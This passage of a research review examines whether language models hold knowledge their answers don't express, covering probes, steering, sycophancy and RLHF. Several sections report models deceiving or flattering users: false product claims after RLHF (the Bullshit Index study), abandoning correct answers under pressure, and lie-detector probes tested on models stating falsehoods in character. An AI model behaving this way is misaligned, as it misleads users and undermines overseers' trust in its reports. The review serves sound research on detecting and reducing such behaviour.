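A frozen probe is more informative than a refit one in these comparisons because training can move information around. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a publicly released version trained by GRPO on mathematics. Nabi probed each of the 28 layers for whether a prompt was one of 200 mathematics problems or one of 200 factual questions.

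The best refit probe had an AUC of 1.00 in both models, but the probe directions had changed. The cosine between a layer's direction before and after training averaged 0.44, with a low of 0.17 around the middle of the network. The hidden states had changed most in the last layer, where the average cosine between the two models' states for the same prompt was 0.49. A researcher who looked only at the refit probes' AUCs could easily have missed these changes.

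The rotation doesn't prove that a frozen probe would have failed, because Nabi didn't apply the old probes to the new model. When two groups are this easy to separate, many directions can separate them. Within the original model, the probe's direction and the difference in means had an average cosine of only 0.85, yet both separated the groups almost perfectly. Nabi also didn't train the second model, so the comparison isolates the effect of GRPO only if that model started from exactly the same parameters.

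Nabi's probe distinguishes types of task rather than true answers from false ones. A classifier using only word frequencies had an AUC of 0.99, so the probe may have needed little more than mathematical vocabulary. The study therefore serves as a warning about method rather than evidence that knowledge survives. In the Datalog experiments, the frozen probe's high AUC shows that at least part of the original direction remained informative after training, which the refit probes could not have shown.

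### Claims that drift from a measured belief

The experiments so far used automatic rewards or example answers. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked at RLHF, using versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B trained for immediate user satisfaction. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for the truth.

In their test, an assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a certain feature. The prompt states that the cheapest product has the feature, states that it doesn't, or gives no information about it. A second language model then records whether the assistant claims that the feature is present. The table gives the share of replies in which Llama-3-8B made this claim.

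| What the prompt says about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues also measured what they call its internal belief. They asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about the feature, rather than using a probe, and took the probability of the first token of its answer. This measure is therefore another model output, and RLHF could have changed it too.

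They then compared these beliefs with the claims in a measure called the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |ρ|, with ρ = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / s) · √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief when it claims a statement is true, μ₀ is its average belief when it claims a statement is false, s is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. ρ is the correlation between belief and claim. An index of 0 means the claims follow the beliefs perfectly (or perfectly contradict them), and 1 means they are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, more than confused about it.

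But the index also rises if the model lowers its threshold for making a positive claim. Suppose its beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a feature is present whenever its belief is above 0.5. Then q is 0.5 and the index is 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.1, q rises to 0.9 and the index to 0.48, although every claim still depends entirely on the belief. This rise is larger than the one in the experiment. The experiment's results fit such a shift fairly well, since RLHF raised the frequency of positive claims most where the measured belief was low.

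The cause makes little difference to the customer. RLHF made false claims far more common, and this is the clearest example here of training on satisfaction making a model less truthful. It is weaker evidence about hidden knowledge, because the correct information was in the prompt and not only in the parameters, and when the prompt gave no information, there was no fact to conceal. A probe that checks whether each statement is true would also miss some of the harm. Literally true but misleading statements became more common, and their estimated harm to the customer nearly doubled.

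### Base models give in too

If alignment were the main cause of sycophancy, base models should resist pressure better than their aligned versions. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this by having other language models argue for a wrong answer, as they did with the question about Kant. They compared base and aligned models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen) under three forms of this pressure, for a total of 12 comparisons. Each comparison used only questions for which both models gave the correct answer a probability above 80% without pressure.

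In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base model switched to a wrong answer at least as often as the aligned one. The two exceptions were in the Mistral family, where the base model still switched answers on 58% and 96% of questions. In Qwen, when the arguments appeared in the user's message, both versions switched answers on 4.8% of questions. When the same arguments appeared as the assistant's own earlier replies, the base model switched on 92.0% and the aligned model on 37.9%. Post-training seems to have made Qwen more resistant to arguments presented this way.

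This is good evidence that a model can abandon a correct answer without alignment training, but it doesn't show that the base and aligned versions do so for the same reason. A base model predicts how a document continues, and a document in which three sources agree on (A) probably continues with (A). That prediction can be accurate even if the base model assigns a high probability to the correct answer in other contexts. A base model also processes the arguments presented as "its own" earlier replies as part of the document, like any other text.

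The aligned Llama model's behaviour also looks more like a response to evidence than sycophancy. When the user's message included arguments from four other models, it switched its answer on 12.75% of questions if three argued for the wrong answer and one dissented, but on 80.25% if all four argued for the wrong answer.

### When the readable answer changes too

A gap between hidden states and output exists only if the correct answer can still be read from the hidden states after the model has switched its answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo's frozen probe, fitted on prompts without pressure, gives little sign of this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the probe's accuracy at the final layer under six of the 12 kinds of pressure they tested.

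| Pressure towards a wrong answer | Model still correct | Frozen probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three unnamed perspectives with weak arguments | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| Three named models with weak arguments | 69.8% | 53.0% |
| The user's own assertion | 56.0% | 35.5% |
| Three named models with strong arguments | 24.3% | 18.8% |
| The same strong arguments as the assistant's earlier replies | 2.3% | 1.5% |
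| The same strong arguments as a tool's output | 2.0% | 0.8% |

Under the strongest pressure, the probe's accuracy is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the answer that can be read at this position has become the wrong one. The probe is also right less often than the model in every row, so it did not uncover a hidden set of correct answers.

This probe may have learned to predict the model's output, which would explain why the two columns fall together. In that case, the correct answer might still be present along another direction, at another token or in an earlier layer. The result is evidence only against a gap that this probe can detect.

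The contrast with the Datalog experiments is still informative. Reinforcement learning shifted the frozen probe's scores, but they still ranked the puzzles correctly. Pressure from other models changed which letter the probe read out. Adding the same amount to every score would restore the correct classification after reinforcement learning but not under pressure, because the arguments favour different wrong letters on different questions.

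### What preference training amplifies

Base models can give in to pressure and preference training can still make the problem worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They start from the standard description of RLHF as a search for high rewards that penalises straying too far from the original model. The ideal result of that search multiplies the original probability of each reply y by a factor that depends on its reward R:

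new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(βR(y))

Here β is the strength of the training. When a user states a false belief, the replies can be sorted into those that agree and those that correct the user. The odds of agreement then change by a simple ratio:

new odds = old odds × M(agree) / M(correct)

M is the average of e^(βR) over the original model's replies of each kind. Suppose the model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, agreeing replies always earn one point more than corrections, and β is 1. The odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so after training the model agrees about 40% of the time. If it had originally agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same rewards would raise that to 0.27%. In this mathematical model, training can amplify an existing tendency but can't create a new one, and it has little effect where the original model is already sure of its reply.

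The reward comes from human comparisons. In the usual reward model, whether it favours agreement depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction, not on how often they prefer it. If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The reward is then higher for corrections on average, although raters slightly preferred the agreeing reply in most pairs.

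Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement, using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several sampled replies made the model more sycophantic on these prompts as the number of samples grew, and less sycophantic on the others. One model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

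These results need not conflict with the comparison of base and aligned models. Shapira and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions and examined what optimising the reward added. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared a base model with one that had been through the whole alignment process. Supervised fine-tuning might reduce a base model's tendency to follow the prompt's wrong answer, and preference training might then restore part of it. The two papers also used different kinds of pressure, and neither tested every training stage on the same questions.

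The theory also gives a reason to expect training to do more than move a threshold. If M(agree) / M(correct) were the same for every prompt, RLHF would add a constant to the log-odds of agreement. But the measured rewards are higher for agreement on some prompts and for correction on others, so training should also change which false claims the model is most likely to accept, and a fixed correction to the logits would not undo that change.

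The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its original rate. In the example, the penalty would be one point and the model would go back to agreeing 20% of the time. This would prevent amplification but leave the original sycophancy in place. The proposal is untested and needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training.

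### Which training, and which failure?

The answer depends on what the training rewards and on how the model fails.

| Training | Failure | Did training open or widen the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that pays for unproved claims | The same answer to every puzzle | Yes, between the probe and the answers, though perhaps not between the probe and the logits |
| Reinforcement learning with a heavy penalty for errors | Declining problems the model could solve | Probably, but without a probe as evidence |
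| Task training after alignment | Inventing answers instead of admitting ignorance | Partly, but alignment was not the cause |
| RLHF for immediate satisfaction | False claims about products | Yes, between two kinds of output, with the hidden states untested |
| Preference training | Agreeing with a user's false claim | It can widen or narrow it, depending on the preferences |
| All of post-training together | Giving in to other models' wrong answers | Not as the main cause, since base models mostly give in at least as often |

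The evidence on preference training is mixed. Pandey compared models before and after it and found that agreement rose in some cases and fell in others, while the signal that separates true from false claims hardly changed. A base model can also have a misplaced threshold before any alignment, as the small Qwen3 model did on the logic problems.

For sycophancy, pretraining most likely supplies the tendency to follow claims in the prompt, and post-training adjusts its strength. Alignment training is a more likely cause when a model that used to answer correctly starts to give the same answer or refusal to almost every question, because a reward can cause that directly. Failures of factual recall are harder to attribute, because Gekhman and colleagues probed only aligned models and Khalil and Mourad examined only outputs.

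## Can steering make the model give the answer it holds?

Suppose a model answers "hydrogen" while a probe still reads "helium" from its hidden states. Steering might make the model answer "helium" without retraining it or rewording the prompt.

### How steering works

A researcher begins by finding a direction. This is usually a difference in means, for example between true and false answers, although some researchers use a linear probe's weights. The researcher then chooses where to add the direction and how strongly, normally by trying several settings on questions set aside for this purpose. While the model generates its reply, the program changes each chosen hidden state to

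h′(l) = h(l) + αv

Here v is the direction and α is the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. The last step is to measure accuracy on new questions and any damage from steering. A common measure of damage is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text with and without steering.

In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), steering made models judge arguments more by their logical form and less by how believable they sounded, but sharply lowered their scores on tests of factual knowledge.

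A direction that works perfectly as a probe may also be useless for steering. In the made-up model, the third number was 2 when A was correct and −2 when B was. If the later layers ignore that number, adding to it doesn't change the answer. If they use it to favour the correct option, adding 4 pushes the model towards A on every question, including those where B is correct. Correcting errors in general requires a direction that helps whichever answer is correct, such as one for telling the truth or not deferring to the user.

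### What a corrected answer proves

Steering can change a model's answer without retrieving a fact, because a truth direction controls what the model reports, regardless of what it has stored. Du and colleagues transferred such a direction from a base model to an aligned one, and it could turn a correct "false" into "true" as readily as the reverse.

A fixed direction can still provide evidence of knowledge. The same vector goes into every run, so it can't contain a hundred unrelated answers. If adding it makes the model give those answers where it had been wrong, they must have come from the model.

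This argument fails when the right answers do have something in common. If the user is wrong in every test question, a direction that makes the model contradict the user will correct many errors. When the only options are YES and NO, contradicting a mistaken user always gives the right answer. With four options, it does so a third of the time if the model guesses among the other three. Steering towards caution will likewise raise the score on a benchmark that rewards caution.

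Good evidence that a model retains knowledge requires a single intervention, chosen without the test answers, that corrects many different errors and leaves correct answers unchanged. It should outperform steering in random directions, because any disturbance will change some answers where the model's top choices were nearly tied. It should also outperform a good prompt. If a prompt brings out the same answers, the model does hold them, but they can be found without using its hidden states.

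### Inference-time intervention

Steering towards truthful answers largely began with *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They fitted a separate probe to the output of every attention head in LLaMA 7B, a base model, to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then selected the 48 best heads and changed each one's output o to

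o′ = o + ασθ

Here θ is the difference-in-means direction for that head, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. With α set to 15, each output moved by 15 standard deviations. A shift that large may take the model far outside its normal states, so its response is weaker evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

The main score multiplies how truthful the written answers are by how informative they are, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". The table compares steering with few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt.

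| LLaMA 7B | Score for written answers | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Steering | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Worked examples | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Both | 51.4% | 32.5% |

The worked examples did better than steering. Steering also barely changed multiple-choice accuracy, which measures only whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. This suggests that steering mostly affected how the model wrote its replies and had little effect on how it ranked the answers.

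The best-known result is for Alpaca, an aligned version of LLaMA 7B. With more data for finding the directions, steering raised Alpaca's score from 32.5% to 65.1%, but its multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. For Vicuna, another aligned version, steering raised the truthfulness score from 55.6% to 88.6%. The combined scores imply that Vicuna's informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%, so some of the gain came from less informative answers.

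The gain from steering depended on the direction used. In a separate comparison on LLaMA 7B, steering along a random direction raised the score for written answers by less than one point, while using the probe's weights raised it by about four and using the difference in means raised it by about twelve.

Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions unchanged to other tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia and from 35.7% to 40.2% on the MMLU exam questions. This is their best evidence of retained knowledge, because one fixed intervention helped with thousands of unrelated facts. However, they didn't compare the intervention with random directions or prompts on these tests. A fixed shift can also help by offsetting a preference for certain answers, as the threshold corrections did on the logic task. In that case, the output logits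 already contained the information.

Later studies found steering less reliable than these averages suggest. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a finding that difference-in-means vectors move behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), success also varies with the prompt, the dataset and the layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Steering works well when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in similar directions. If those directions vary widely, the average difference may resemble hardly any of the individual ones.

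### Writing a probe's answer into the model

A fixed direction treats every question alike. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo instead calculate a different change for each question. They train two linear probes on the same hidden state, taken just before the model names an option. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option that the model will choose. The method, called KAPPA, changes the hidden state so that the prediction probe's scores match those of the knowledge probe:

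h′ = h + P (PᵀP)⁻¹ (α·k − p)

Here k and p are the lists of scores that the knowledge and prediction probes give the options, and P is the prediction probe's weight matrix. The formula makes the smallest change to h that achieves the match. With α = 1, the new prediction scores equal the knowledge scores, and a larger α exaggerates them.

The made-up model's final state was (1, 3, 2), which gave A a score of 1 and B a score of 3, so the model answered B even though A was correct. Suppose the knowledge probe reads the third number and gives A a score of 2 and B a score of −2. With α = 1, KAPPA changes the state to (2, −2, 2), and the model gives A a probability of 98%.

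The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its knowledge probe, and the same model after KAPPA at six layers.

| Benchmark | Model | Knowledge probe | Model with KAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 76.3% | 73.5% |
| BBQ, stereotypes about age | 59.9% | 89.1% | 76.8% |
| BBH, algorithmic puzzles | 45.1% | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
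| MMLU, science and technology | 54.7% | 54.9% | 54.2% |
| MMLU, social sciences | 74.0% | 73.4% | 70.5% |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gain on TruthfulQA was smaller, from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its probe reached 80.1%. The gap between model and probe was narrower in larger models. On TruthfulQA, it was about 22 points for Qwen3-4B and under 10 for Qwen3-32B.

The gap almost disappears on most of the exam questions, which test factual knowledge most directly. It is largest on TruthfulQA and BBQ, where the right answers share a pattern that a probe could learn. In about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is that the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose that option 13% to 27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38% to 51%. The probe for questions about age had 8,832 labelled training examples, so it could have learned to choose that option more often without reading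 any judgment the model had already made.

The argument from a fixed vector doesn't apply to KAPPA, because its change to the hidden state depends on a trained classifier's answer to each question. In effect, KAPPA writes this probe's answer into the hidden state, so it can lower accuracy when the probe is less accurate than the model. On GSM8K, Qwen3-14B scored 63.5% and its knowledge probe 56.6%, and applying KAPPA at one layer lowered the model's accuracy to 53.0%.

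Park and colleagues compared KAPPA with a fixed difference-in-means vector, which raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 62.3%. They did not compare it with random directions or a prompt asking the model to be careful. Probes trained on one benchmark usually transferred poorly to others, though they had some success between similar ones. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own answers on TruthfulQA, KAPPA raised accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%. On GSM8K, the same model scored 91.6% when it wrote its own answers and 47.8% in the multiple-choice format, where KAPPA had added less than two points.

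The study shows that both the probe's answer and the choice the model is about to make can be read from the same hidden state, and that changing the state along the prediction probe's directions changes the choice. Its claim that many errors stem from unused knowledge needs a further control, such as a classifier trained only on the words of the questions.

### Steering against sycophancy

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) steered two small aligned models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered TruthfulQA questions, and the user then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the models then changed to wrong ones.

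Probes on Gemma's residual stream distinguished sycophantic from steadfast replies with 99.6% accuracy, but steering the residual stream hardly helped. The two kinds of reply differ in phrases such as "My apologies", so the probes may have detected the wording. Steering a small set of middle-layer attention heads worked better.

| | Gemma, sycophancy rate | Gemma, second answer correct | Llama, sycophancy rate | Llama, second answer correct |
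|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Random direction in the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Probe direction in the heads | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |

The steering beat the random direction on both measures. It also beat the instruction, although only by about one point for Llama's second answers. The benefit was smaller when Genadi and colleagues applied the same settings to exam questions (MMLU) and science questions (ARC). Gemma's sycophancy rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC. For Llama on MMLU, the instruction did slightly better than steering.

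Steering could lower the sycophancy rate by making the model stubborn. A model that never changed its answer would have a sycophancy rate of zero, but it would also repeat all its mistakes. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the share of questions on which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one rose from about 11% to 18% for Gemma and fell from about 12% to 11% for Llama. Stubbornness alone would have reduced both. Steering therefore seems to have helped the models keep correct answers without blocking useful corrections. However, those answers were already in the conversation, so the models didn't have to retrieve them from their parameters.

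The published replies also show why it is important to count new errors. When asked about the colour of Greek and Roman statues, the unsteered Gemma model gave a second answer that at least described them as coloured. The steered model answered that most had a whitish, natural appearance, which is the misconception the question tests.

Steering along a general truthfulness direction improved Gemma's accuracy but barely changed how often the model gave in. Across the heads, this direction had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 with the sycophancy direction. This agrees with Ying and colleagues' finding that ordinary truth probes mostly miss sycophancy in aligned models.

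In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) directly tested whether steering against sycophancy merely makes a model contradict the user. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They then steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model in two ways. Steering raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of the four, it also lowered that score when the user was right, as we would expect if steering made the model contradict the user in general.

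Human raters judged the written replies and found that steering DeepSeek raised the share stating the correct fact by 17 points when the user was wrong and by 3 points when the user was right. In Qwen, the gains were 1.6 and 0 points. DeepSeek therefore passed the test on its written replies but failed it on its internal scores, so whether steering works depends on the measure. On a separate set of 1,024 factual claims, steering did not reliably improve forced-choice accuracy in DeepSeek, Qwen or Gemma-3-27B.

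Luo and colleagues also showed that beating a random direction is an easy test. In Qwen, random directions matched for side effects produced 26.5% of the full effect on average, while directions only loosely similar to the chosen one (a cosine of about 0.3) produced 73%. A direction can therefore steer the model successfully without being the one the model uses to represent sycophancy.

Removing a component is easier to interpret than adding a direction, because an added direction could itself supply the answer. When Chen and colleagues switched off an opinion head, the model gave the correct answer again, and switching off the head could not have supplied that answer.

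### Good probes often steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Two aligned Gemma models had to work each concept into their replies while still following the user's instruction and writing fluently. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting averaged 0.894, difference-in-means steering 0.239 and steering with a linear probe's weights 0.098. The difference in means and the probe detected the same concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of about 0.94.

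Stronger steering always made the models follow instructions less well. The best steering method, which learns to detect and steer at the same time, reached 0.543. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the benchmark's poor results for sparse autoencoders. With features selected using labelled examples, the autoencoders came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. But LoRA had scored only 0.615 in the original comparison, well below prompting. The benchmark tests whether a model mentions a concept, so it provides little evidence about factual accuracy, but its results show why a steering study needs a prompt as a baseline.

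Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured why good probes can steer badly. They tested a series of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how much examples of the same class vary, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes the direction avoid noisy parts of the hidden state, which helps a probe, while a large λ brings it closer to the difference in means. In three aligned models, the best probes for truthfulness had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. But when the side effects on neutral text were equal, steering with these probes moved the margin between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as far as steering with the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, so the size of the mismatch between probing and steering depends on the concept.

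Steering failed more clearly in other 2026 results. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a probe identified invented people and things with an AUC of 1.000, but steering along its direction barely changed the model's behaviour and could make fabrication worse. Rotating the direction 15 degrees towards a refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% on one test. The mismatch was already present before instruction tuning, so alignment did not create it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along its hallucination probes' directions corrected 0% of errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a milder result, in which steering two aligned models along a correctness probe's direction didn't consistently raise accuracy.

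Given these failures, a high AUC is little reason to expect steering to succeed. The knowledge may still be present, since another direction or a more complicated intervention might work.

### Errors corrected and errors caused

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) counted both corrections and new mistakes in a medical task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read 400 patient messages and recognised 65 of the 144 that described a hazard. A probe separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982. They then steered the model with the average difference in its activations between the hazards it had caught and those it had missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had originally caught.

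This is a net gain on the hazardous cases, but the researchers computed the direction from the same cases used to test it. At a lower strength, the direction corrected five errors, fewer than the seven corrected by a random direction. The count of 19 against 4 also excludes any new false alarms among the harmless messages.

The probe's AUC may overstate how well the model represented hazard, because the hazardous and harmless messages mostly came from different sources. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A classifier that used only a message's origin would have an AUC of about 0.83.

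The other methods Basu and colleagues tried did no better. In a different model, built around named medical concepts, adjusting the relevant concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Adjusting random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29. Steering Qwen with sparse autoencoder features changed no answers, possibly only because the intervention was too weak.

Sadeghi and Becker looked more directly for recoverable facts. They selected questions that a model got wrong with greedy decoding but right in at least one of five samples, then steered the model along a direction towards "unknown". This corrected 11% of the errors in Llama, 3% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma, while a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9% respectively. Each set had only 33 to 71 questions, and a direction towards "unknown" is an odd choice for retrieving a name.

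Steering was much better at making the model decline to answer. The model declined 18 to 44 percentage points more often when its wrong answers varied between samples, but only 2 to 5 points more often when it kept giving the same wrong answer. Steering can therefore reduce some false claims without recovering the correct answers.

### Applying the test

The table shows how the main studies fare on four parts of the test.

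| Study | Errors corrected | Correct answers kept | Beats random directions? | Beats a prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Many in written replies, few in multiple choice | Only net gains reported | Yes | No |
| Park and colleagues | Many on truthfulness and bias, few on exams | Net losses where the probe is weak | Not tested | Not tested |
| Genadi and colleagues | Some abandoned answers restored | Mostly | Yes | Usually |
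| Luo and colleagues | Clear gain in one model's written replies | Depends on the measure | Yes, for Qwen's average score | Not tested |
| Basu and colleagues, best method | 19 of 79 | 61 of 65 hazards still caught | Not at low strength | Not tested |
| Sadeghi and Becker, recoverable facts | 3% to 11% | Slightly more refusals | No | Not tested |

Genadi and colleagues come closest to passing, but the correct answer was already in the conversation. Li and colleagues found wider transfer, which is better evidence that steering can bring out stored facts, but the gains were under five points and the experiments lacked the necessary controls. None of these studies steered a model on the hardest cases from Gekhman and colleagues, in which a probe ranked the correct answer first but the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

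## When does a successful probe show an ability the model could use?

Suppose a probe reads "helium" from a model that answers "hydrogen". We can conclude that the model could have answered "helium" only if two things are true. The probe has to be reading the model's own knowledge, not something the probe learned from its labels or picked up from the wording. The model also has to be able to use that knowledge to answer. The probe's accuracy can stay high even when one of these conditions fails.

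### Can the probe memorise the task?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb, using hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "river" might always count as an adverb. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They then calculated

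selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, since the network could have memorised most of the answers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first layer.

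*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its control tag is always the same, so a probe does best by memorising each word's tag. Part of the difference between the two scores may therefore reflect the difference between the two tasks.

With factual questions, a probe might also learn the facts from its labels. A control task with random labels can't test for this if all the names in the test data are new, because no probe can predict a random label for a name it has never seen. Gekhman and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping every subject and answer in the training data out of the test data. But a probe might also learn a shortcut that works on new questions, such as favoring answers that sound plausible, and neither the control task nor the separation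 of the data would detect that.

If researchers suspect that a probe relies on a particular shortcut, they can design a control for it. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

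### Truth, plausibility and obedience

True statements are usually more probable than false ones, so a probe trained on simple facts may learn to detect probability rather than truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes might track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. To tell these apart, researchers need cases where the true answer is less likely than a false one.

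von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, created such cases by having Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models play 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each character answered about 100 yes-or-no questions. The researchers kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants, so the models had the right answers and stated the opposite in character.

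Researchers tested eight probes from earlier work. Most did well on Llama when the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a character prompt, but a probe can pass that test by detecting the character. They then put both kinds of answer after the character prompt. The AUC of one probe, which reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

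Another test paired a correct answer that broke the user's instructions with a wrong answer that followed them. The user asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the candidate replies were "(13)" and "[11]". Of the nine probes tested, counting two versions of one probe, eight had AUCs between 0.03 and 0.39, meaning they usually ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets above the right answer in the wrong brackets. The ninth had an AUC of 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on a test in which a character privately held a false belief. One of the eight, with an AUC of 0.046, was a contrast between "yes" and "no" replies, much like the direction that had detected sleeper agents so well.

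The researchers trained a new linear probe on simple facts and on examples in which the prompt instructs the model to give the false answer. This probe scored 1.000 on all three of their confound tests and 0.976 on the characters' answers with a shared prompt. This is good evidence that Llama still represents a statement as false while it plays a character who believes it. On a yes-or-no question, knowing which answer is false is enough to identify the right one.

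However, a probe that passes the known confound tests may still have other confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

### Predicting one model's success from another

Question difficulty is a separate confound. Most models will answer a question about an obscure film incorrectly, and a probe can learn to predict this from the film's name alone. *Masked by Consensus* tests whether a model's hidden states contain any further information about its own chances of answering correctly.

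The study used three aligned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three collections of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. A probe read the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model wrote anything, and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Other probes made the same prediction about the same model from the hidden states of a different model that had read the question. The difference is

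premium gap = AUC from the model's own states − best AUC from another model's states

On the full factual tests, where the other models included the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap between probes using a model's own states and probes using other models' states was between −0.012 and 0.002 for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, and about 0.02 for Gemma. In mathematics, the models' own states gave no advantage. Taken alone, these results suggest that the probes mostly detect how hard a question is.

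The researchers point out that any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A signal in Gemma's internal states that predicts Gemma's failure therefore usually predicts Llama's too, even if the signal comes from Gemma's own attempt to retrieve the answer. To remove this overlap, the researchers tested the unchanged probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

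On these questions, a model's own states predicted its success better than other models' states did on all three factual collections. The gap was 0.015 to 0.034 when averaged over layers and 0.03 to 0.08 at the best layer. It was near zero in the early layers, appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth, as we would expect if it comes from each model's own retrieval of facts. In mathematics, a model's own states still had no consistent advantage, and on one of the two collections the other models' states usually predicted success better.

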